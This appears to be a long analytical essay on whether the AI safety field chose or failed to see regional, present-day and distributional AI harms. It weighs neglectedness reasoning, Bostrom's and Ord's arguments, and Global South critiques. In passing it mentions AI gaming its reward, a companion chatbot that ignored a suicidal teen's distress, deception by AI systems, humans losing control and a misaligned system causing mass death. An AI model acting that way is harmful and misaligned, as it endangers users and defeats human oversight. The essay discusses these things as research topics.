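# Did the AI safety field set regional harms aside by choice or fail to see them?

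## The harms in question, and the difference between choosing and overlooking

The AI safety field is a loose network of researchers, funders, laboratories and institutes that work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of that, though authors set the threshold differently. The field took shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), and its first subject was alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Much of the early thinking came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines far more capable than humans. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety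 and Ethics Research*, describe how the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward signal. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or effort does the most good. Ranking problems was therefore part of the field's culture from early on, and the present dispute is about the problems that ended up low in that ranking.

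AI ethics is the research community that studies harms of AI systems to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. It grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and has had two main conferences of its own since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the AI ethics and AI safety literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found that words for racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared almost only in ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk almost only in safety papers. The two communities also tend to diagnose the same failure differently. If a hiring model rejects qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to look for a badly specified objective, and an ethics researcher for the history of discrimination behind the data. Their topics do overlap, however,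 and both communities now study weak governance, opaque models and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that another group of researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing. The complaint has changed little since. In September 2026 the heads of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, were again warning of runaway systems and extinction. Domino and Weedon replied in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) by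 asking what AI was doing to people and their rights now. They added that people decide which risks to name and measure, and that this determines which harms have to wait.

AI safety researchers who focus on existential risk have published little on present-day harms, on harms outside the West, and on who bears the costs of AI. Some defend this as a deliberate choice, since other fields covered those harms and few people worked on extinction. Others reply that some routes to catastrophe, especially authoritarian misuse, run through the places these researchers neglected, so in making that choice they also overlooked part of the risk they meant to study. A third group accepts that the exclusion was deliberate but considers it unjust. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes this position and traces the field's priorities to what it describes as deep ties to eugenics and to utopian thinking about humanity's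 future.

### Time, place and who pays

"Regional harms" is a convenient shorthand for everything that the critics say is missing, but it covers three separate exclusions.

One way to sort the harms is by time, separating those that have already happened from those that are forecast. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) recounts testimony to Congress from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. He had told a companion chatbot of severe distress, and it neither suggested professional help nor alerted a guardian. This harm has already happened, and it happened in the United States, to a user whose language and culture the developers knew well.

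*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World, covers the exclusion by place. Its example is Tigrinya, a language with up to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis, and a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Part of the explanation is technical. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) notes that practitioners in the Global South (loosely, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) often use language models off the shelf, with safety filters that engineers designed in English. Their users may mix Hindi and English in one message, which the usual benchmarks rarely do.

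Other regional harms are institutional. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, separates model risks, which come from what a system is capable of, from deployment risks, which arise once an institution uses it. Deployment risks include a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of finance and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a new country, because the proposals that come with it assume working courts, empowered data protection authorities and a press strong enough to expose failures. She calls deception and AI-assisted bioweapons legitimate concerns, but says the people who define safety measure model risks and overlook deployment risks.

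Finally, distributional harm lies in who bears the burdens of AI and who gets the benefits. The United Nations panel's example is deepfake pornography. The vast majority of its targets are women, and attacks on female journalists can drive women out of public life. A count of fake videos would not capture this harm, because the same number spread evenly over the population would do a different kind of damage.

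The Tigrinya case is a present-day harm, a non-Western harm and a distributional harm, since it falls on people who had no say in the software. A harm can easily fit one of these categories without the others, but the debate often treats the three as one, perhaps because cases like this fit them all. Suppose that in ten years somebody uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the outbreak begins in Lagos. That harm is non-Western but not present-day, and it isn't mainly distributional because it would kill people everywhere. The panel also cites an economic scenario in which automating most tasks raises output roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply and labour's share of income drops from about 60 percent toward zero. That harm is purely distributional, but it lies in the future and could happen entirely inside rich countries.

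A reason for one exclusion may therefore not justify another. The usual defence appeals to neglectedness, the idea that adding people and money to a problem has higher expected value when few people and little money are already devoted to it. Researchers who use this defence rank problems by their size and by how crowded they are, and neither criterion is a reason to ignore Lagos.

Even the exclusion by time is less simple than it looks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers used the labels "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the words ran together four dimensions:

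- **Capabilities:** whether the research concerns today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further off.
- **Certainty:** whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the researcher considers harms at every scale or gives priority to the very large.

Each is a spectrum, and a research question can rank high on one and low on another. One author they examined defined "near-term" by when an issue arises and "long-term" by how advanced the technology is, so his two terms were not opposites. The division leads researchers to overlook questions in the middle. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that nobody can later reverse, or change what people expect of privacy for generations. Neither camp's label fits these lasting effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone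 focused most of their work on these middle questions because other researchers had neglected them.

The labels also lead to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today. Bristow and colleagues also object to "near-term" because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and the label can make the people who study them sound short-sighted.

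The four dimensions clarify the vocabulary of time, but none concerns where a harm occurs or whom it affects. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the belief that society should help its worst-off members first, but as a motive that leads some researchers to study global fairness.

### What makes an omission a choice

Every field leaves problems out, and it doesn't have to explain every omission. An omission is deliberate prioritization if the researchers considered working on the problem, stated the scope of their work, and gave a reason for that scope, and if someone keeps checking that the reason still holds. It is blindness if nobody considered the problem, or if nobody has gone back to check the reason for dropping it.

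The signs of a deliberate choice that outsiders can most easily verify are a stated scope and a stated reason for it. Prunkl and Whittlestone urged researchers to provide both. They praised the political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on AI governance for announcing its focus on extreme risks, but said it could have explained more of the reasoning. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a technical agenda from 2020, concedes in its preface that it neglects "many non-existential safety and social issues", so the omission can hardly have been an oversight. It also says it does not aim to show that existential safety overrides other ethical priorities. It supports its choice of subject mainly by observing that no technical research agenda known to its writers discussed existential risk from AI at length.

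That observation dates from 2020. By September 2026, Domino and Weedon were complaining that imagined catastrophes dominated the mainstream discussion of AI risk. Public attention is different from research effort, so their complaint does not refute the 2020 rationale, but it is a reason to check whether it still holds. The most common reasons for the omission, such as "others cover those harms" and "hardly anyone works on extinction", are factual claims about how many people work on what, and they can go out of date without anyone noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a habit of dividing the labour in which one side says, in effect, "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". That plan is sensible, but it stops being so if neither side ever asks whether the other has done its part, or who handles the problems in between.

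Some cases fit neither definition. The blog post *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* compares AI vendors with Facebook in Myanmar, where the company's teams received at least fifteen warnings about harm to the Rohingya minority and put other work first. Ignorance cannot explain that decision after so many warnings. But setting a harm aside without a stated scope or a reason that others can examine does not count as deliberate prioritization. Such undeclared choices are hard to tell from oversights using only published work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh face this difficulty too. They define disengagement between the two communities as a deliberate refusal but classify papers by their text, so a paper whose author never considered the other community lands in the same category as one whose author weighed its concerns and declined to engage with them.

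A field can also set a problem aside by choice and later fail to see it, because its members change over time. Its founders may have compared several problems, picked one and written down why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of intellectual monoculture. A newcomer to such a community probably learns which problems are serious from people she already trusts, and may never see the comparison that led the founders to set other problems aside. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who deploys AI in African healthcare, describes the result as a conversation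 with canonical texts from Oxford and Berkeley and conferences in San Francisco and London. One person's impression can't show that nobody ever considered Africa, but it does suggest how an assumption about who builds AI, and whom it harms, could pass from one cohort to the next without anybody choosing it again.

### Where the positions part

Four questions separate the positions.

Whether the field chose to set regional harms aside is a question about what founders, funders and later researchers considered and wrote down, and whether anyone revisited it.

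The defence assumes that other fields cover the harms AI safety leaves out. If AI ethics, development research and human rights organisations lack the people, money or access to do that work, the defence loses one of its main premises, even if its advocates sincerely believed it.

**Does authoritarian misuse lead to global catastrophe?** Authoritarian misuse is the use of AI by rulers or would-be rulers to watch, control or repress people, or to seize and keep power. The critics need to show a pathway, a chain of events that leads from such use to a catastrophe. One possible pathway ends in lock-in, where a regime or other state of affairs becomes so stable that it is very hard to reverse. Repression can be terrible for one country without endangering the whole world, so each link in the chain needs separate examination.

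**Would regional research change prevention?** Even if a pathway does run through Nairobi or Yangon, the best place to block it might still be a laboratory in California, and knowing more about local conditions might not change the work done in that laboratory.

The last two questions matter most in the argument between defenders and critics. If the answer to both is yes, the omission was a mistake by the field's own standard of reducing catastrophic risk, even if the founders chose it knowingly. The charge of injustice does not depend on either answer, because someone who believes a field owes attention to the people AI harms will make that charge whether or not those harms ever threaten anyone else.

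## The defence: limited effort should go to the largest and least-covered risks

The case for putting extinction first starts from the fact that it would destroy humanity's future as well as kill everyone alive at the time. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion, so killing the last 1 percent of people would also prevent everything they and their descendants would have done in that time.

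Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and a life lasts about a century, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation. Space settlement and digital minds would make the figure vastly larger, but the argument hardly depends on them. Compared with 100 million lives, the harm from an automated welfare system with no way to appeal looks small, and so does nearly every other harm that critics want the field to study.

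From this Bostrom derives a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as an aid to setting priorities and says it has no absolute validity. He thinks people need such an aid because altruism is too scarce for them to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". That description is ungenerous to other people's causes, but the underlying point is hard to dispute, since a researcher who spends a year on one problem cannot spend that year on another.

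The 10¹⁶ figure depends on assumptions that many people reject. Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who sees no duty to bring people into existence can think extinction is terrible for those it kills without counting the lives that never happen. Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also condemn extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, saw humanity's future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. But a duty of loyalty doesn't quantify the value of preventing extinction, so it can't show that doing so outranks every other cause, and Bostrom accepts that the priority may vary a good deal between moral theories. He is more tentative still in his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) about whether we should instead help people who need it now. He writes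 that the easy answer is to do both, and that "perhaps the easy answer is the correct answer".

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, reached the same priority after working on global poverty. He had advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank, and had founded a society whose members pledged more than £1 billion to effective charities. He writes that he turned to existential risk slowly, after concluding that threats to humanity's future were as real and urgent as present suffering, "yet even more neglected". He also thought that future people might be even less able to protect themselves than today's dispossessed. Near the beginning of the book, he sets aside "many important risks" that are not existential. Given his earlier work, it is hard to argue that he overlooked people in poor countries when he made this choice.

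### When the danger is near

The defence also has a version for the many people who will never accept that they owe much to the year 30,000. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave AI capable of transforming society a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. On that timeline, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

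How far this supports the defence depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in February 2026, collects several estimates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent probability to extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put it at 0.38 percent. In a world of 8 billion people, even 0.38 percent comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and a risk of that size deserves substantial funding even without counting people not yet born.

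Shulman and Thornley apply this reasoning to public policy in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They prefer this argument to one based on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. The longtermist argument is unsuitable, they say, because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and no democratic government could adopt that policy.

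However, a risk can deserve more effort without deserving it first. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, shows how quickly the ranking can change when only present lives count. It suggests that $10 billion would perhaps reduce existential risk by one percentage point, saving lives 20 times more cheaply than the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. On these figures, existential risk is a contender for top priority but does not clearly rank first unless future generations are given moderate weight.

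The near-term version gains a wider audience, but it also covers less than the far-future version. Another forum post, *X-risk mitigation does actually require longtermism*, observes that every existential catastrophe short of extinction, such as the lock-in of bad values, counts as one only because it ruins humanity's long-term potential. Someone who cares only about the living can object to what a permanent dictatorship does to them, but has no further reason to object to its lasting another thousand years. In a reply to Alexander, the philosopher William MacAskill worried that a campaign about imminent death could miss the possibility that researchers solve alignment and people then use AI to lock in poor values, which he believed could destroy a large share of the future's expected value.

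### Three ratios

High stakes alone don't tell anyone where to work. By one estimate ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and it might still be a poor choice of career if nobody knows how to slow it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* combines the stakes with two other considerations. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving devised the first version of the framework, and 80,000 Hours made it quantitative with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It expresses the good that one more person can do as a product of three ratios:

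(good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ one extra person)

Scale, the ratio on the left, measures the good done for each percent of the problem solved. Solvability, in the middle, measures how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve; in practice, 80,000 Hours asks what doubling the effort would achieve. Neglectedness, on the right, measures how much one extra person increases the effort, which is 10 percent if ten people already work on the problem and 0.01 percent if 10,000 do. Multiplying the ratios cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person.

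Neglectedness matters because effort has diminishing returns. People usually take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals can achieve less. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already put great effort into it, so a new donor may do more good elsewhere.

Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold difference. It is reasonably confident in a lead of four points (a factor of 100) and treats three points or fewer as a close call. It also warns of ways to misuse the method. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so malaria will look more pressing than global health, which includes it, and a motivated person could make almost any problem look better or worse by defining it more narrowly or broadly. Scale and neglectedness must refer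 to the same problem. Neglect is a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, since they may have left it alone because nothing works. Even obscure problems usually have someone working on them, so the organisation assumes that each already receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

These rules are sensible, but they leave a lot to the judgment of whoever fills in the numbers. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the framework, argues that the method gives the third ratio too much weight. Whatever the right weight, the claim that other fields cover regional harms enters the calculation through this ratio.

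### Why AI comes first

In its February article, 80,000 Hours ranks the challenges of advanced AI as the most pressing problems facing humanity. It argues that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields and so transform society as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did. The change could come much faster if AI systems also take over AI research and build their own successors. A transformation at that speed would bring existential risks, including humans losing control of AI systems and a small group seizing power. 80,000 Hours concludes that people can reduce these risks but few are trying.

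To support the last claim, the article cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. 80,000 Hours suspects this is an undercount, because the analysis included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It estimates that the true number is a few thousand. By that estimate, about as many people work on what may be the world's largest risk as work for the Nature Conservancy, which employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. The World Health Organization employs more than 8,000.

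Benjamin Hilton, who wrote an earlier 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, gave a lower estimate of around 300 people working on it directly, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 100 to 1,500. He put spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. He explained in a comment under his announcement that he had counted only work on existential safety, not broader AI ethics. The estimates use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't yield a precise growth rate. But if the workforce has grown from 300 to 3,000 while the stakes and solvability stayed the same, each newcomer now does about a tenth as much good as before. That would lower the problem's score by two points on the 80,000 Hours scale. It could easily still rank first, but with a smaller lead.

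The comparisons with conservation and public health, including the one with The Nature Conservancy's staff, show that existential AI risk has few workers relative to those fields. They don't show that it has few relative to AI's present harms, let alone that enough people study AI's effects in Ethiopia or Myanmar. To support those conclusions, one would have to count the people who work on AI ethics, digital rights and development, and find out where they work and on what.

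80,000 Hours replies directly to people who think that current dangers should come first. It mentions chatbots that have encouraged suicide, racist and sexist outputs, and deepfake scams, and says that lots of people should work on them. It also says that the two kinds of work don't always compete, since research into making models do what people want could help prevent a future system from taking power and could keep a present one from discriminating against marginalised groups. Where they do compete, it argues that careers are short and recommends that many people, "though not all!", concentrate on the worst cases. That is a milder position than the one critics attack when they call talk of extinction a distraction. But the current dangers the article lists are mostly ones that also occur in rich countries, and a reader could accept the whole reply without thinking about where AI harms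 people or whose institutions fail to stop it.

### Who should do the work

Defenders can also appeal to comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains it with two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave. Carlie would produce 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If there is room for only one person in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units rather than 6. Dave should do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is the better researcher, because he gives up 3 units by doing it and she would give up 5.

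By the same reasoning, a machine-learning researcher might be better at finding bias in lending software than some of the people who do it for a living, but should still leave that work to them if hardly anyone else can study deception in frontier models. Some institutions have made a similar division official. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, left bias outside its remit.

However, 80,000 Hours points out that comparative advantage matters only when other people respond to one's choice. If Dave will go into outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing by joining him and should do research, even though her talents lie elsewhere. To respond to each other, people need to know which jobs are vacant, be willing to act on that information, and agree to some extent on what is worth doing. Members of the effective altruism community, for whom the article was written, may meet these conditions.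 But a digital rights group in Kampala, with its own funders and emergencies, probably doesn't know which problems a laboratory in San Francisco has decided to leave to it, and might not agree to take them on if it did.

Comparative advantage is also a better guide for individuals than for a whole field, because individuals mostly have to work with the skills they already have, while a field can choose whom to train and hire. If a field has an advantage in computer science, that is partly because it recruited computer scientists. 80,000 Hours points out in *Doing good together* that anthropologists played a major role against Ebola because they understood the burial practices that were spreading it, and says the effective altruism community will want people from almost every academic discipline in the long term. A specialist in Burmese politics would fit that advice quite well, and hiring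 one need not take anybody off alignment research.

### A worked example

An example makes the method easier to judge. The numbers below and the units of stakes are invented. Assuming all three problems are equally solvable, the value of adding one person to a problem is proportional to its stakes divided by the number of people already working on it.

| Problem | Stakes | People already working | Value of the next person |
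|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Existential risk from AI | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Present harms of AI, as one block | 10 | 5,000 | 0.002 |
| AI-backed repression in weakly governed states | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

When present harms are treated as a single block, existential risk comes out ahead by a factor of 50, which supports the defence. That result would hold even if the estimates were quite far off. Present harms would draw level only if their stakes were 500 instead of 10, or if only 100 of the 5,000 people were actually working on them. A researcher who chose alignment on the basis of those two rows would have made a reasonable decision.

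The row for repression changes the order, because the next person working on it does two and a half times as much good as one working on existential risk and 125 times as much as one working on the block. The only change is that repression is now counted separately. If it had been inside the block all along, it made up half the stakes and had 20 of the 5,000 workers. The block's average of 0.002 did not show this, because thousands of people working on other problems, such as biased hiring in Europe, made the whole category look crowded.

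This comparison doesn't prove the critics right, because it sets a narrow problem against a broad one, which 80,000 Hours warns about. A defender can pick a narrow problem too. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 people in existential risk study a particular kind of deception by AI systems, and that this problem has stakes of 20. The next person to work on it is worth 0.5, twice as much as the next person to work on repression. Repression's lead of two and a half times in the first comparison is also less than one point on the logarithmic scale, which 80,000 Hours would call close even if the numbers were real.

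The comparison also depends heavily on who counts among the 20. At 50 people, the value of the next one falls to 0.1 and repression loses its lead over existential risk. There are surely more than 50 people if the count includes journalists who trace exports of surveillance equipment, lawyers who defend dissidents and area specialists who follow a particular security service. These groups might belong in it, but many of their members may know little about AI. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only people who are consciously working on the problem and to lower the solvability score when others are making progress on it indirectly. Either method can be fair if one applies it to every row. If 3,000 people really work on existential risk, the value of the next one there falls to 0.033, and repression stays ahead until 150 people work on it.

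So the method can support the field's priorities, but "present harms" is too broad a category to use in the comparison. Someone has to break it into parts, look for people working on each part, and do the same for existential risk.

### Setting aside a harm and setting aside a place

The defence is strongest when a harm is small on a global scale or when competent people are already dealing with it. An alignment researcher can reasonably leave a faulty credit-scoring model to consumer lawyers, if any are available to handle it. Even a harm that nobody is working on can be too small to come first.

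A large risk may depend partly on what happens in a particular country, so a country can't be ranked as if it were a single problem with its own size and number of people working on it. In the invented figures, repression had stakes of 5, which covered only the harm to the people living under it. If a tenth of the existential risk also depended on these states, their stakes would rise from 5 to 15 and the value of the next person from 0.25 to 0.75. If none of it did, the figures would stay the same. A researcher who wants to put the largest risks first has to find out which of these cases is closer to the truth, and she can't use the method to do so because it needs the answer as an input.

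The defenders' own definitions give them reason to consider authoritarian rule. Ord includes among existential risks the possibility that humanity might "get locked into a failed world with no way back". Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance might make a regime impossible to overthrow. 80,000 Hours, which has a separate profile on the concentration of power, lists a long-lasting authoritarian regime among the things that future AI could help a small group establish. Bostrom had a stable global regime in mind, which is a long way from a police state in one country, but a field that defines its subject this way can't treat authoritarian rule as outside its scope.

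Bostrom warned that new money for existential risk could go to minor dangers that established disciplines know how to study, at the expense of more important ones that would require an inconvenient change of focus. He counted totalitarianism among the important ones, along with machine superintelligence. He was thinking of academic research in general, but the warning also applies to a field whose members know more about benchmarks and model weights than about secret police.

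His arithmetic also creates a problem for the defence. If the stakes are as high as he says, the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on total existential risk, good or bad, almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. By the same reasoning, nobody can dismiss work against repression in Uganda just because it directly helps a limited number of Ugandans. They would have to estimate its effect on existential risk, and Bostrom accepts in his FAQ that conventional philanthropy may change the probability of future war and oppression. The effect of the Uganda work might be negligible, or even harmful if it provoked a government into building better surveillance.

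80,000 Hours suggests that the effective altruism community should devote roughly 5 to 30 percent of its resources to gathering information, through research or by trying new approaches. It regrets that almost everyone clusters in a few popular areas. Even at 5 percent, a field of 1,100 people would have 55 gathering information, and it would be odd if none of them looked at what governments in Kampala or Yangon were doing with AI.

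## The reply: routes to catastrophe pass through the places left out

Some critics agree that the largest risks should come first but argue that the field misunderstands how those risks arise. They attribute this to its focus on AI models and the laboratories that build them, with little attention to the societies where people use the models.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) draws on disaster research, which treats risk as the combination of a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure. The paper defines a hazard as the source of danger, a vulnerability as a weakness that allows the danger to materialise, and exposure as the surface where the two meet. An earthquake, for example, is a hazard that kills nobody in an empty desert, where there is no exposure, and far fewer people in a city of reinforced buildings than in one of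 loose brick, which is more vulnerable.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why this matters for AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone uses an AI model to make and release a dangerous pathogen, a 1 in 2 chance that local health services then miss the outbreak until it is large, and a 1 in 5 chance that travellers then carry it around the world. The chance of a global outbreak is 1 in 1,000. Model safeguards that halved the chance of a release would halve that risk, and so would better clinics that halved the chance of missing the outbreak. A researcher who tests only the model learns about the chance of a release, but can't tell from it whether the overall risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

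A good defense of the field's priorities is that a safeguard in the model protects every country at once, while a better clinic protects one district. That could make the model the better investment even if all three factors matter equally. But this is a claim about costs and benefits, so anyone who makes it needs at least a rough estimate for the other two factors.

### Present harms as risk factors

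Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, looked for such connections in AI systems that already existed or were close to deployment. They used Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, which may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not destroy civilization but could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

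They hypothesise that several documented effects of AI work in the same way. The recommender systems that choose what people see on social media can spread false claims about vaccines, and a public that believes those claims will cope badly with the next pandemic. Political polarisation makes it harder to pass laws against any large danger. A race between states to build better AI could divert money and attention from other threats and raise the chance of war. It could also tempt developers to neglect safety, which would make the field's central worry, a powerful system with the wrong goals, more likely.

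Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew these links as a diagram, with arrows from AI's effects to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics, environmental collapse, natural disasters, unaligned AI and a stable repressive regime. Tension between states affected five of the six. AI surveillance of citizens affected only the repressive regime, so they tentatively ranked surveillance as less of a concern. They called any such conclusion speculative, since counting arrows doesn't measure how strong each one is, and a single strong link to a permanent global dictatorship could outweigh several weak ones.

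This argument supports only part of the critics' case. It gives people who worry about extinction a reason to study present harms, but the most important arrows in the diagram start from rivalry between powers such as the United States and China, and the critics don't accuse AI safety researchers of neglecting the United States. Some of the weaknesses the paper identifies are not regional. The Biological Weapons Convention, which is supposed to protect everyone, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so their diagram can't show whether the systems they discuss make the world more dangerous on balance.

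### Catastrophe by accumulation

A more ambitious version of the argument is that smaller harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline, typically after a superintelligent system pursues the wrong goal. She cites Ord, who used "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event". The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until some event triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

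Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals have learned to turn household devices into weapons against infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order or work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier world might have recovered from the blackout in about a month.

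The two hypotheses call for different kinds of prevention. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need centralised control, like nuclear non-proliferation. Accumulative risks need many monitoring bodies, each watching one sector and sharing data with the others, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She argues that the current separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed, which she calls the risk fragmentation problem. Some of the monitoring has to be local if the disruptions begin locally.

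One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but weaker evidence for an unrecoverable collapse, because economies and supply chains recovered.

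*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a deeper criticism, arguing that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In reality people strike, vote, sue and organise boycotts, and any of these could slow a harmful trend or reverse it. Jedlička makes the same criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit and colleagues, which describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles. His criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly too strong, since she allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in her account their resistance adds to the decline, because it leads governments to watch them more closely.

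Jedlička's objection makes the accumulative hypothesis less likely, but regional conditions still matter. If opposition stops small harms from accumulating, the danger should be greatest where opposition is weakest. Finding those places requires knowledge of courts, unions and newspapers that no test of a model provides. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about a scenario in which AI displaces workers until many can't afford basic necessities. Much of the work of managing that risk would have to happen outside the model, in how a society adopts AI and looks after displaced workers.

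### Suffering a catastrophe and starting one

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, apply the argument to particular vulnerabilities. Their paper, for the Canadian think tank CIGI, concerns systems able to do economically valuable work at least as well as humans, which they expected within five to ten years. They describe six dangers:

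- **Economic decline:** countries that export cheap labour lose their advantage when foreign companies bring the work home and automate it.
- **Armed conflict:** autonomous weapons and AI-designed bioweapons reach regions that already have many wars. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017.
- **Authoritarian rule:** governments with weak courts and a history of repression gain cheaper ways to watch and punish dissidents.
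- **Manipulation:** people who trust AI more, and have had less schooling, may be easier to deceive.
- **Cultural subordination:** models trained mostly on Western material carry Western norms into schools, offices and government.
- **Mass death:** a misaligned system kills very many people, and possibly everyone.

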